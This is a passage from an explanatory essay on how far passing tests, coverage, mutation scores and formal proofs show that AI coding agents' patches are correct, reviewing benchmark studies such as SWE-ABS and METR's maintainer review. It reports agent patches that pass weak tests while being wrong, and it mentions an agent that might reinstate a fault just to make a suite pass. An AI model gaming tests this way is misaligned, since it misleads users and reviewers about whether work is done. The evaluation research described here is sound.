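The evidence for such forecasts has been mixed. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 1997 that it remained unclear exactly how any of these measures related to the correctness of the software. In 2008, Smith and Williams, in *A Survey on Code Coverage as a Stopping Criterion for Unit Testing*, called the evidence on coverage as a predictor of quality "conflicting and inconclusive", although most of the developers they surveyed still used coverage.

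Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and also find more faults, so a correlation between coverage and fault detection may be due only to suite size. A fair comparison has to hold the number of tests fixed. Mutation scores are calculated from planted faults, so a study that also uses planted faults to stand for real ones shows only how well the score predicts faults much like those used to calculate it.

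Recent work on coding agents often uses coverage and mutation to improve a test suite instead of grading it. Fawcett's rebuilding tool uses mutation to check the tests it generates. SWE-ABS, which strengthened SWE-bench's tests by targeting uncovered code and plausible mistakes, found wrong patches that the original tests had accepted. This work supports using coverage and mutation to find gaps, but it doesn't establish what share of real faults a suite with a score of, say, 90% will catch.

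If no test runs a line that the agent changed, no test can catch a fault in it. High coverage does not show that the tests would catch faults in the lines they do run, so a reviewer learns more from the list of changed lines that no test ran than from the overall coverage percentage.

### Passing tests as a random sample

Even when we can't show that a program never fails, we can estimate how often it will fail from a finite number of tests, provided they are a random sample of real use.

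The arithmetic uses a formula from Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose that each input has the same probability *p* of making the program fail. The chance of at least one failure in *n* independent inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean run:

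```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large
```

If a program passes n random tests with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For example, 300 passes with no failures support a failure rate below 1%, since a program that failed on 1% of inputs would pass 300 random tests only 4.9% of the time. Supporting a rate below one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million passes with no failures.

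A 95% confidence level means that if the program's failure rate were at the limit, the method would wrongly put it below the limit 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular program is good enough, which also depends on how good such programs usually are.

Passing a small test suite establishes very little about how often the code fails. The median SWE-bench task has 52 scoring tests. If those were a random sample of real use, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5.6%. Under the same assumption, passing the three tests for `get_upload` would show only that the rate is below 63%.

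However, those tests are not a random sample. Zhu and colleagues call random testing representative when the inputs follow the pattern of actual operation. Developers instead choose unit tests that seem important, easy to write or likely to fail. These tests may be harder than ordinary use, with many empty files and strange names, or they may omit cases the developer also forgot while writing the code. Either way, 3/*n* doesn't describe how often users will meet a failure.

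The tests in a suite aren't independent of each other. Ten tests that each request a differently named PDF file may all depend on the same few lines of code, and running an unchanged test a hundred times adds no new inputs. Once an agent has used tests to guide its repairs, they are no longer a fresh sample of the code's behaviour.

Hand-picked tests can still be better than random ones at finding faults. If upload sizes are whole numbers spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 MB, a random upload has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exactly 100 MB. A random tester would need about 3,000 uploads for a 95% chance of trying that size, while a developer who knows that mistakes often occur at limits can write one test for it.

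A random sample also describes only the use it was drawn from. If people later start uploading much larger files to the site, the old bound may no longer apply. It never covered attackers, who deliberately look for inputs that fail.

### The limit for very reliable systems

For some software, even a perfect random sample of tests can't be large enough. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which designers ask for a failure probability of 10^−7 to 10^−9 on a mission of one to ten hours. At 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

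Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as people fix its bugs, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six recorded stages of repair. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve and calculated that, for a system handling ten inputs a second, people would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend continued that far.

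The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail independently once in a million inputs, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written, ran them on a million inputs, and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that versions are independent enough for a very reliable system requires measuring how often they fail together, which takes as much testing as before.

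Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. They add that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so few will benefit this much.

Their conclusion applies to extreme requirements, and there is room for disagreement about less extreme ones. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that measuring reliability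 is unlikely to be practical everywhere.

Such measurements are practical for much ordinary software. If a website can tolerate one failed download in 10,000, the rule of three requires about 30,000 random requests without a failure, and a busy site may record that many in a day. Replaying them against the changed program takes little computing power, but a person or another program still has to decide whether each of the 30,000 answers is right.

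## Semantic correctness: whether the tests expect the right behaviour

The third premise is that the tests expect what the person who asked for the change wanted.

A change can pass the tests, follow the written specification, or do what the requester wanted, and it can do one of these without doing the others. The version of `upload_fee` with 150 in place of 100 passed its tests but broke the site's rule of charging for files over 100 MB. Suppose the owner wrote that rule because large uploads are expensive to store. A function that follows the rule exactly also passes the tests, but a guest can still split a 300 MB video into four 75 MB parts and store it for free, which is probably not what the owner wanted. An agent can avoid the 150 MB mistake by reading the rule carefully, but neither the rule nor the tests cover split files, so the agent would have to ask or guess how to handle them.

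Even a short request can have two readings. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A test on the list 1, 2, 3 passes under both readings. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. He argues that language models widen it because their code looks right and people read less of it.

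### A suite that covers every input of a wrong program

Adding more tests doesn't help if the expected values are wrong. Suppose the site's owner writes that "owners and administrators may delete a file", meaning that either may do so. An agent takes it to mean that a person must be both:

```python
def may_delete(is_owner, is_admin):
    return is_owner and is_admin
```

The function has only four possible inputs, and the suite tests all of them:

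| Owner of the file | Administrator | Tests expect | The site's owner wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Refused | Allowed |
| No | Yes | Refused | Allowed |
| No | No | Refused | Refused |

All four tests pass. Coverage is 100%, and so is the mutation score, because any mutant that changes an answer fails a test. The function is still wrong for half its inputs. If a programmer corrected it, two tests would fail, and an agent told to make the suite pass might well put the fault back.

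### The oracle problem

A test can check a program's output only if someone knows what the right output is, and often nobody does. Researchers call this the oracle problem, after the term "test oracle", which dates to a 1978 paper by Howden.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) observes that nearly four decades of research had produced many advances in generating test inputs automatically, but none of them showed whether the resulting outputs were right.

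For some programs, the right answer is unavailable in principle. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, considered programs that people write to find an answer they don't already have. Programs that forecast next week's weather or run a large simulation are examples. The 30,000 replayed downloads are a milder case, because a person could check each answer but is unlikely to.

Barr and colleagues define the ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they note that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Real oracles can fail in two ways. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a miss when the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm when the tester believes the program failed although it behaved properly.

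Some oracles need no knowledge of what the program is for. Almost any program should avoid crashing, so a tool can feed it random inputs and watch for crashes. To check anything more specific, the tool needs a source of right answers. Barr and colleagues classified 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles taken from formal specifications, and only 56 with testing when no automatic oracle is available. Yet Barr and colleagues say most testers in industry have no formal specification, so a person has to judge the outputs.

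### The Django flush case

In the Django task where the agent's patch flushed on every write, the test writers knew what behaviour they wanted, but their assertion checked something weaker. Text that a program writes may wait in memory until enough has built up, and a flush sends it on at once. Django's commands write through a wrapper around the real output stream, and the reported fault was that calling `flush` on this wrapper had no effect on the underlying stream.

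Gao compared two models' repairs. Devstral gave the wrapper a `flush` method that passes the call on whenever the stream supports it, as the Django developers' own fix does. Qwen instead made the wrapper's `write` method flush the stream each time, and left the wrapper's `flush` as it was. The test puts a recorder in place of the stream's own flush function and then goes through four steps:

| Step in the test | Devstral's patch | Qwen's patch |
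|---|---|---|
| Write "Working..." | No flush | Flushes the stream |
| Call `flush` on the wrapper | Flushes the stream | No flush |
| Write "OK" | No flush | Flushes the stream |
| Assert that something flushed the stream | Passes | Passes |

This test goes from failing to passing with either patch, so its results can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, Gao cleared the recorder after a write and then called `flush`. Qwen's patch failed this check because the recorder stayed empty, while Devstral's patch and the official fix both passed.

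With Qwen's patch, an explicit `flush` has nothing left to do if every write flushes the stream and all the text goes through the wrapper. Gao also ran a version of the test that wrote directly to the underlying stream and then called `flush` on the wrapper. In that test, nothing flushed the stream with Qwen's patch.

The patch also broke writing to output objects that have no flush function. Django's wrapper could write to these objects before the change, and it still can with the official fix. Qwen's patch tries to call the missing function after every write, which raises an exception. None of the official checks that Gao ran on the patch used such an object, so they all passed, and the model's output described the fix as supported.

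Even a correct patch can pass this test for the wrong reason. When Gao removed the explicit `flush` call from the test, the assertion still held with the official fix. Python normally flushes a stream object when disposing of it, and that flush seems to have reached the recorder. The assertion failed once Gao also bypassed the wrapper's writes and kept Python from disposing of the wrapper.

A better test would check that a call to `flush` on the wrapper reaches the stream before returning. A second test would check that writing to an output without a flush function still works. The first requirement comes from the bug report, but the second comes only from the old program's behaviour, which somebody has to think of checking. Both of Qwen's attempts produced the same patch, so this is a single case and doesn't show how often such patches occur.

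### Checking without knowing the exact answer

Testers have several ways to check outputs when they don't know exactly what the outputs should be. Each checks something easier to know than the full answer, so each lets some wrong programs pass.

**Property-based testing** uses a statement that must hold for every input. The tester writes the statement, and a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For the upload fee, the properties might be that no fee is negative and that a member never pays more than a guest:

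```python
def test_fee_properties():
    for _ in range(10_000):
        size = random.randint(1, 1000)
        member_fee = upload_fee(size, True)
        guest_fee = upload_fee(size, False)
        assert member_fee >= 0
        assert member_fee <= guest_fee
```

The first version of `upload_fee` gave members a fee of −2 on small files. About one random size in ten triggers that fault, so this test would find it almost at once, without the tester having to work out any fees. But the test would also pass a function that always returns 0, or one that starts charging at 150 MB, because both functions have the two properties. Lahiri reports that properties written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of faults from large Java projects. An older tool for inferring properties had missed some of the bugs they caught.

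**Metamorphic testing** checks a relation between several outputs of the same program. Suppose a program computes *e*^*x*, and nobody knows the correct value of *e*^0.3 to many decimal places. Barr and colleagues point out that *e*^*a* times *e*^−*a* always equals 1, so a tester can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check whether the results multiply to 1. The method also works for programs whose outputs aren't numbers. For example, a search for pages that match either of two queries should find at least as many pages as a search for one of them alone.

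However, many wrong functions satisfy the same relation. A program that computes 2^*x* passes the check on 0.3 and −0.3, because 2^0.3 times 2^−0.3 is also 1. Requiring an input of 1 to give about 2.718 would expose the error, but the tester would again need to know a correct answer. Finding good relations is also hard to automate, and people usually work them out by studying the program.

One of Gao's cases shows what such checks can catch and miss. A model wrote code that compares two nodes of an XML document to decide which comes first. The code passed the visible sorting example, but it contained a counter that changed with every call, so it could report both that A comes before B and that B comes before A. A tester can tell that this is wrong without knowing the right order, because no sensible ordering allows both. When Gao removed the counter, the comparisons became consistent. But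 after parts of the document had moved, they gave the right order in only 8 of 28 cases, while the official version got all 28 right.

**Differential testing** runs two programs on the same input and compares the results. The second program can be an independent solution to the same problem, but Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs often share mistakes. Two agents given the same ambiguous request may well misread it in the same way. For a change to existing code, the old version is usually a better comparison. Barr and colleagues describe regression testing as assuming that the old version is right about everything the change should leave alone.

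In the flush case, running the old and new code side by side on an output without a flush function would have revealed the crash. It would have missed that an explicit `flush` still did nothing, because the old code had the same fault.

In *DEEPDIFF*, Sarker and Lahiri (2026) apply the method to patches for security faults. Each fault comes with an input that crashes the program. The patched program should treat that input differently, but it should normally behave as before on inputs that never caused a crash. In one example, from OpenSC, the code converted a name to a number and used the number as a position in a table without checking that the table was long enough. An incorrect patch stopped the crash by rejecting every name that the program could convert, including valid ones. The patched program still built and passed the project's tests. Trying one valid name on both versions exposes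 the error, because the old program creates a file and the patched one refuses.

To measure how well this works, Sarker and Lahiri used 134 correct patches and 251 incorrect ones, all of which stopped the original crash. They made the incorrect ones by altering the developers' fixes, for instance by reversing a condition. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and looking only for crashes or build failures identified 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing their behaviour with the old program's identified 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct ones. An incorrect patch was therefore about three and a half times as likely to be flagged as a correct one, so a flag justifies a closer look but not automatic rejection.

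The comparison found 64% of the incorrect patches with inputs that Claude Opus 4.6 devised after studying each patch, but only 10% with inputs that the researchers produced by mechanically altering the crashing one. These rates might differ for agents' own mistakes, which may be less simple than a reversed condition.

The false alarms are harder to remove. In another OpenSC fault, the developers' fix deliberately made the program stop and return an error where the old version had carried on without crashing. A comparison can prove that two versions differ on some input, but someone still has to decide which version is right. If the comparison finds no difference, the versions could still differ on inputs it didn't try.

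### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof covers the inputs that tests don't try. In languages such as Dafny, Verus and Lean, a programmer can write a machine-checkable specification next to the code. A precondition describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition describes what must be true of the result. A program called a verifier checks the proof and accepts the code only if the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition. Within the proof's assumptions, this removes the completeness gap, but the postcondition may still require the wrong behaviour.

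Here is a Dafny function that should return the largest number in a list, simplified from an example by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*:

```
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The postcondition, the line that starts with `ensures`, requires only that the result is not negative. The verifier accepts the function because 0 is not negative, but the function returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. A proper postcondition would require that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger.

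Agents have become fairly good at meeting a given specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that models produced verified code from formal specifications with success rates of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. It also reports that the best single-model success rate on an older task, completing the proofs of Dafny programs that already have their code and specification, rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%. The vericoding benchmark has more than 12,000 problems and the older Dafny one has 782, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

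Success rates are much lower when the model also has to work out the specification from an ordinary description. Vempaty and colleagues' system succeeded in 535 of 6,870 attempts on 687 problems, or 7.8%. The best previously published rate for those problems was 5.5%, from GPT-5.5. The systems had different numbers of attempts and chances to repair their work, so these rates don't establish which is better. The problems also differ from those in the vericoding benchmark, so having to write the specification may not account for all of the drop in success rates.

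A high verification rate can be very weak evidence that programs behave correctly. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another group's published system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so they contained no general statement about their results for Dafny to prove. The system's prompt supplied examples of correct results in a form that Dafny assumes to be true during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The verifier still established some useful facts, such as that the programs always finish.

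Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. Vempaty and colleagues warn against dismissing all the others, because a postcondition written directly into the code can also be meaningful. Their own system requires every program to refer to a specification, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. These figures only approximate how often the specification was wrong, because some failures may have other causes, such as a mistake in a test.

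The usual defect is a specification so weak that some incorrect programs satisfy it as well as correct ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a problem that required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a model trained to write Dafny specifications. It found 60 specifications that were too weak, 51 that the verifier could not prove, and only four that were trivial, requiring almost nothing.

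Experts can miss weak specifications too. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires that everything in the result appears in both lists and that nothing appears twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain. It also needs to require that every element the lists share appears in the result.

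An automated check exposed that flaw by altering a known correct result and seeing whether the specification rejected the altered version. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) likewise found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote postconditions that were too weak. The code passed verification against them, but ordinary test assertions revealed the problem. A few examples with known answers can therefore catch mistakes that a proof covering every input misses.

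A specification can also cover too little of how people use the code. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and Theorem, produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. It took its specifications from fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that feed random data to a library and check for crashes. Each proof shows that the harness never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs.

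Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. In their example, the harness for a small library that reads data in pieces opens the data, reads once and closes it, which is safe for every input. But the library limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length remaining, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof about the harness is valid but doesn't rule out this bug. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls and have published them for 29 libraries, though they expect the proofs to be much harder.

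The proofs also assume that the proof checker is sound and that a mathematical model of the processor and operating system matches the real ones. These assumptions are the same for every program, so people can examine them once and rely on them many times. But whether a specification captures what someone wanted is a new question for each change, and Lahiri argues that only the user can answer it.

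### When the requester has not decided

One could reply that the user often can't settle it either. The owner of the upload site may never have thought about whether a file of exactly 100 MB should be free. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) acknowledges that many programs may satisfy a specification, and that the specification and the user's description together may not show which program the user meant. If intent is that indefinite, perhaps "correct" can only mean "passes the tests that everyone agreed on". Barr and colleagues mention a related view that human judges are always right and correctness becomes "a subjective human assessment".

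The reply is sound for cases that really are open. If the owner has no view on whether to charge for a file of exactly 100 MB, and nothing else the owner wants depends on that choice, then either behaviour is acceptable, and calling one of them wrong would mean inventing a requirement.

But most of the faults described above are not open in this way. The owner never considered what a member should pay for a 50 MB file, but would recognise a fee of −2 as a mistake, because the point of a fee is to collect money. People have general goals, and these have consequences for cases they haven't thought about. If "correct" meant only passing the agreed tests, a function that stored the answers to those tests and crashed on every other input would be correct, but no requester would accept it.

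The site's owner could look at the tests for `may_delete` and say that two are wrong, which would make no sense if the tests defined what is right. A defender of this view could answer that the owner never properly agreed to those tests, but proper agreement depends on what the owner would say after understanding each case, which is a standard outside the tests.

A narrower version of the view is more defensible. Two parties can define a finished job as one that passes certain tests, as they might in a contract. SWE-bench uses this kind of definition to mark tasks resolved. This gives "finished" an exact meaning and avoids disputes, but it doesn't change what the program does for its users.

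A tool can also ask the user about cases the request leaves open. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs for a request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user a possible test for one of these inputs and asks whether the expected result is right. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, the system discards the candidates that keep duplicates.

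In a study of 15 professional developers, this help raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that people can often decide what should happen in a concrete case that they would not have thought to specify. The method depends on disagreement between the candidates, so if they all misread the request in the same way, the system won't ask about it.

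## How often changes that pass are wrong

Researchers estimate how often passing changes are wrong by rechecking changes that passed their tests more thoroughly. Their estimates range from about 1% of passing changes to more than 30%. They differ mostly because the researchers put different amounts of effort into finding faults and counted different things as wrong.

### Program repair before language models

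Research on this question began before coding agents. Earlier repair tools generated many small edits to a faulty program, ran the test suite on each one and kept any that passed. Researchers called these edits "plausible" patches, and called a patch "correct" only if it fixed the fault.

Many plausible patches were not correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports that Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found most of the plausible patches they studied to be equivalent to deleting the feature. If a test checks only that a program no longer crashes on some input, a patch can pass by removing the code that handles that input. Another group examined 84 plausible patches for bugs in Defects4J and judged only 11 correct. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) found that a second test suite, hidden from the repair tool, helped expose incorrect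 patches.

Those tools had only the tests as a guide to what the code should do. Wang and colleagues warn that the older conclusions may not apply to agents on SWE-bench, which work from the issue text instead.

### Checking patches by hand

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) examined 251 patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4 that had passed all their SWE-bench tests. Three researchers independently compared each one with the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers had accepted. They classed 32 patches as incorrect and 37 as incomplete, and found that another nine changed different files or functions from the reference patch. The paper attributes all 78 of these passes, 31% of the total, to weak tests.

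That figure depends on their judgement. A patch to a different file can still be right, and without those nine the share is 27%. One published example of an incorrect fix also looks doubtful. The issue asked for a way to iterate over Django's `OrderedSet` in reverse. The researchers write that the reference patch reverses the set's underlying dictionary while the agent's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys, so the outputs are entirely different. But iterating over a Python dictionary gives its keys in either direction, so two patches that fit this description should give the same items in the same order.

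The study also reports that excluding the suspicious patches lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Weak tests explain only part of this drop, because the lower score also excludes 82 patches for issues whose text or comments already contained the solution. Those patches are little evidence of the agent's skill, but they may be correct.

On SWE-bench Verified, 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (22%) were incorrect or incomplete. OpenAI screened those tasks largely for tests that reject good solutions, but a test that accepts every good solution can still accept bad ones.

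### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

Later studies relied less on reading and more on running the code. They used differential testing, with the reference patch as the second program.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and reviewed the cases where an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results. One task was to make the curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python charting library, handle missing data. One agent's patch removed missing values from the x and y lists separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test, where both lists had missing values, but failed when only x did.

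The study found 176 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 170 of the patches on Lite and 92 of those on Verified. The researchers also repaired the software that reads test results from the log, which exposed 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified, including some that the new tests had also rejected. In one Django task, a test's log entry ran over two lines, and the old software recorded the test's name as "Regression for #9362". Nearly half of the cases on Verified therefore involved misread test results, a problem that better tests alone would not have fixed.

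These counts don't measure the error rate of passing patches in general. On Verified, the new tests rejected 15.7% of the patches tested, but all the patches tested came from the 26 tasks whose original tests the researchers had already found insufficient.

Wang and colleagues studied all 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's whole test suite, not just the files that SWE-bench uses for scoring. After excluding flaky tests and tests of coding conventions, they found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed existing tests that the reference patch passed.

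They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference patch, and it succeeded for 260 patches (29.6%). The researchers examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in sympy, the algebra library. When the user had switched off automatic evaluation, sympy rejected valid points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so sympy then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. An undecided case involved saving and reloading a chart in matplotlib. With the agent's patch, the reloaded chart lost its link to the canvas it was drawn on, whereas the reference patch kept the link. The issue covered only the crash during saving, so it didn't establish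 whether the link mattered.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the 22 wrong patches in the sample that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. More tests would not narrow this range much, because someone would first have to decide what the software should do in the undecided cases.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens a test suite

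In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched harder for faults by using GPT-5 to add tests in two stages.

In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a technique called program slicing finds the code most closely connected to the change. It traces variables from the changed lines forwards, to lines that use the values set there, and backwards, to lines that supplied the values used there. It stays within the same function or class to keep the work manageable. A coverage tool shows which of these lines no test has run, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.

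In the second stage, GPT-5 writes mutants that look like reasonable fixes and pass the existing tests but get the issue slightly wrong, unlike mechanical mutants, which are made by edits such as swapping a plus for a minus. For example, the astronomy library astropy reads a type of data file in which the word "NO" marks a missing value, and the issue was a request to ignore capitalization. The reference patch converts each word to capitals before comparing it. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the existing tests covered only the two spellings it accepted.

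Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong mutant passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If a mutant that behaves like the reference patch fails, some test is too strict, and GPT-5 loosens it.

The paper's main example comes from Django, which can start the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database. The issue asked Django to pass the password in `PGPASSWORD`, an environment variable, meaning a named value that a program receives when it starts. Simplified, the two versions are:

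```python
# The developers' fix
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)

# An agent's patch
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd
```

An environment variable has to be text, so `str` converts the password. Without that conversion, a password stored in the site's settings as the number 123456 causes an error. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that lacked the conversion passed it. They failed a new test that used a numeric password.

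The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The original tests appear to be no better on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where scores on a sample of 150 tasks fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

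The same paper reports that UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of those 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Only the search for faults had changed, so a low rate of known faults may just mean that the search wasn't thorough.

The simplest step, running GPT-5's initial tests, produced most of the effect, lowering scores by an average of 10.3 points. Adding tests for uncovered lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and the mutants increased it to 14.6. Coverage may have added little because many of the faulty lines had already run without causing any assertion to fail.

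### Whether the new tests are right

A stricter test suite can also reject good patches. SWE-ABS inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks (10.6%) had tests that required something specific to the reference patch. In one pytest task, the program crashed when it tried to display certain binary values. The reference patch shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test enforced that limit, although the issue didn't mention length.

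The researchers corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Even so, the 53 tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the original 11,041.

The paper calls all 2,184 rejected patches semantically incorrect, which is more than its evidence establishes. Two of its authors examined a sample of 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. But they were explaining why patches failed tests that their own team had produced, and no outside developers judged the patches. Wang and colleagues examined patches that behaved differently from the reference patch and couldn't reach a verdict on two-thirds of them.

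The password example is open to the same doubt, because the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Someone could reasonably call the missing conversion a bug, since a site owner might well type a number into the settings and get a confusing error. Someone else could argue that a password ought to be text and that the agent did what the issue asked. The 19.8% is best read as the share of passing patches that fail a stricter but still fallible test suite. The true share of wrong patches could be lower, if some of those failures were unfair, or higher, because the new suites can miss bugs too.

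### What project maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that used human reviewers instead of extra tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

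The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original fixes, without being told which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of these, although all 47 had been merged into the real project. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

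The models' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below their test scores, or 24.2 points after adjusting for noise in maintainers' decisions. Even with this adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on a 68% acceptance rate from 47 patches, which has a margin of error of about 13 points. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

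The 24-point gap includes patches that worked, so it is not a rate of faulty code. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not properly fix the issue, and some broke other code. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which METR classed as code quality problems. Passing tests is no evidence about style, so a rejection for style does not show that the tests missed a fault.

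The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Acceptance barely rose with Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

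The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being acceptable. When METR counted every passing patch rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the gap came from patches that needed only minor changes.

METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The maintainers had no automated checks, but they also overlooked missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR adds that newer models might give different results.

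### Requirements that come up in code review

A change can fix a bug and still miss a requirement that a reviewer would insist on and a program can check. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 303 tasks built around such requirements. The researchers collected comments that reviewers had made on real changes, then had a language model plant a bug in another project where the same requirement would make sense. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the requirement.

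In one task, the data library pandas must raise an error when it cannot save a type of data, and the reviewer requires the error message to include the type's name. A patch that raises an error with only the message "unsupported type" fixes the bug but does not meet the requirement.

Four models produced 644 patches that passed the tests for the bug. Of these, 221 (34.3%) broke a requirement stated in the instructions. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, the share was 29.5%, and it rose to 45.4% when the instructions left the requirement out.

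Some of these failures are functional. The requirements that GPT-5.5 met least often included fixing a bug everywhere it occurs and releasing resources such as open files. A patch that fails to meet either one can cause serious problems. Leaving a type name out of an error message is less serious, though it might make the error harder for a user to diagnose.

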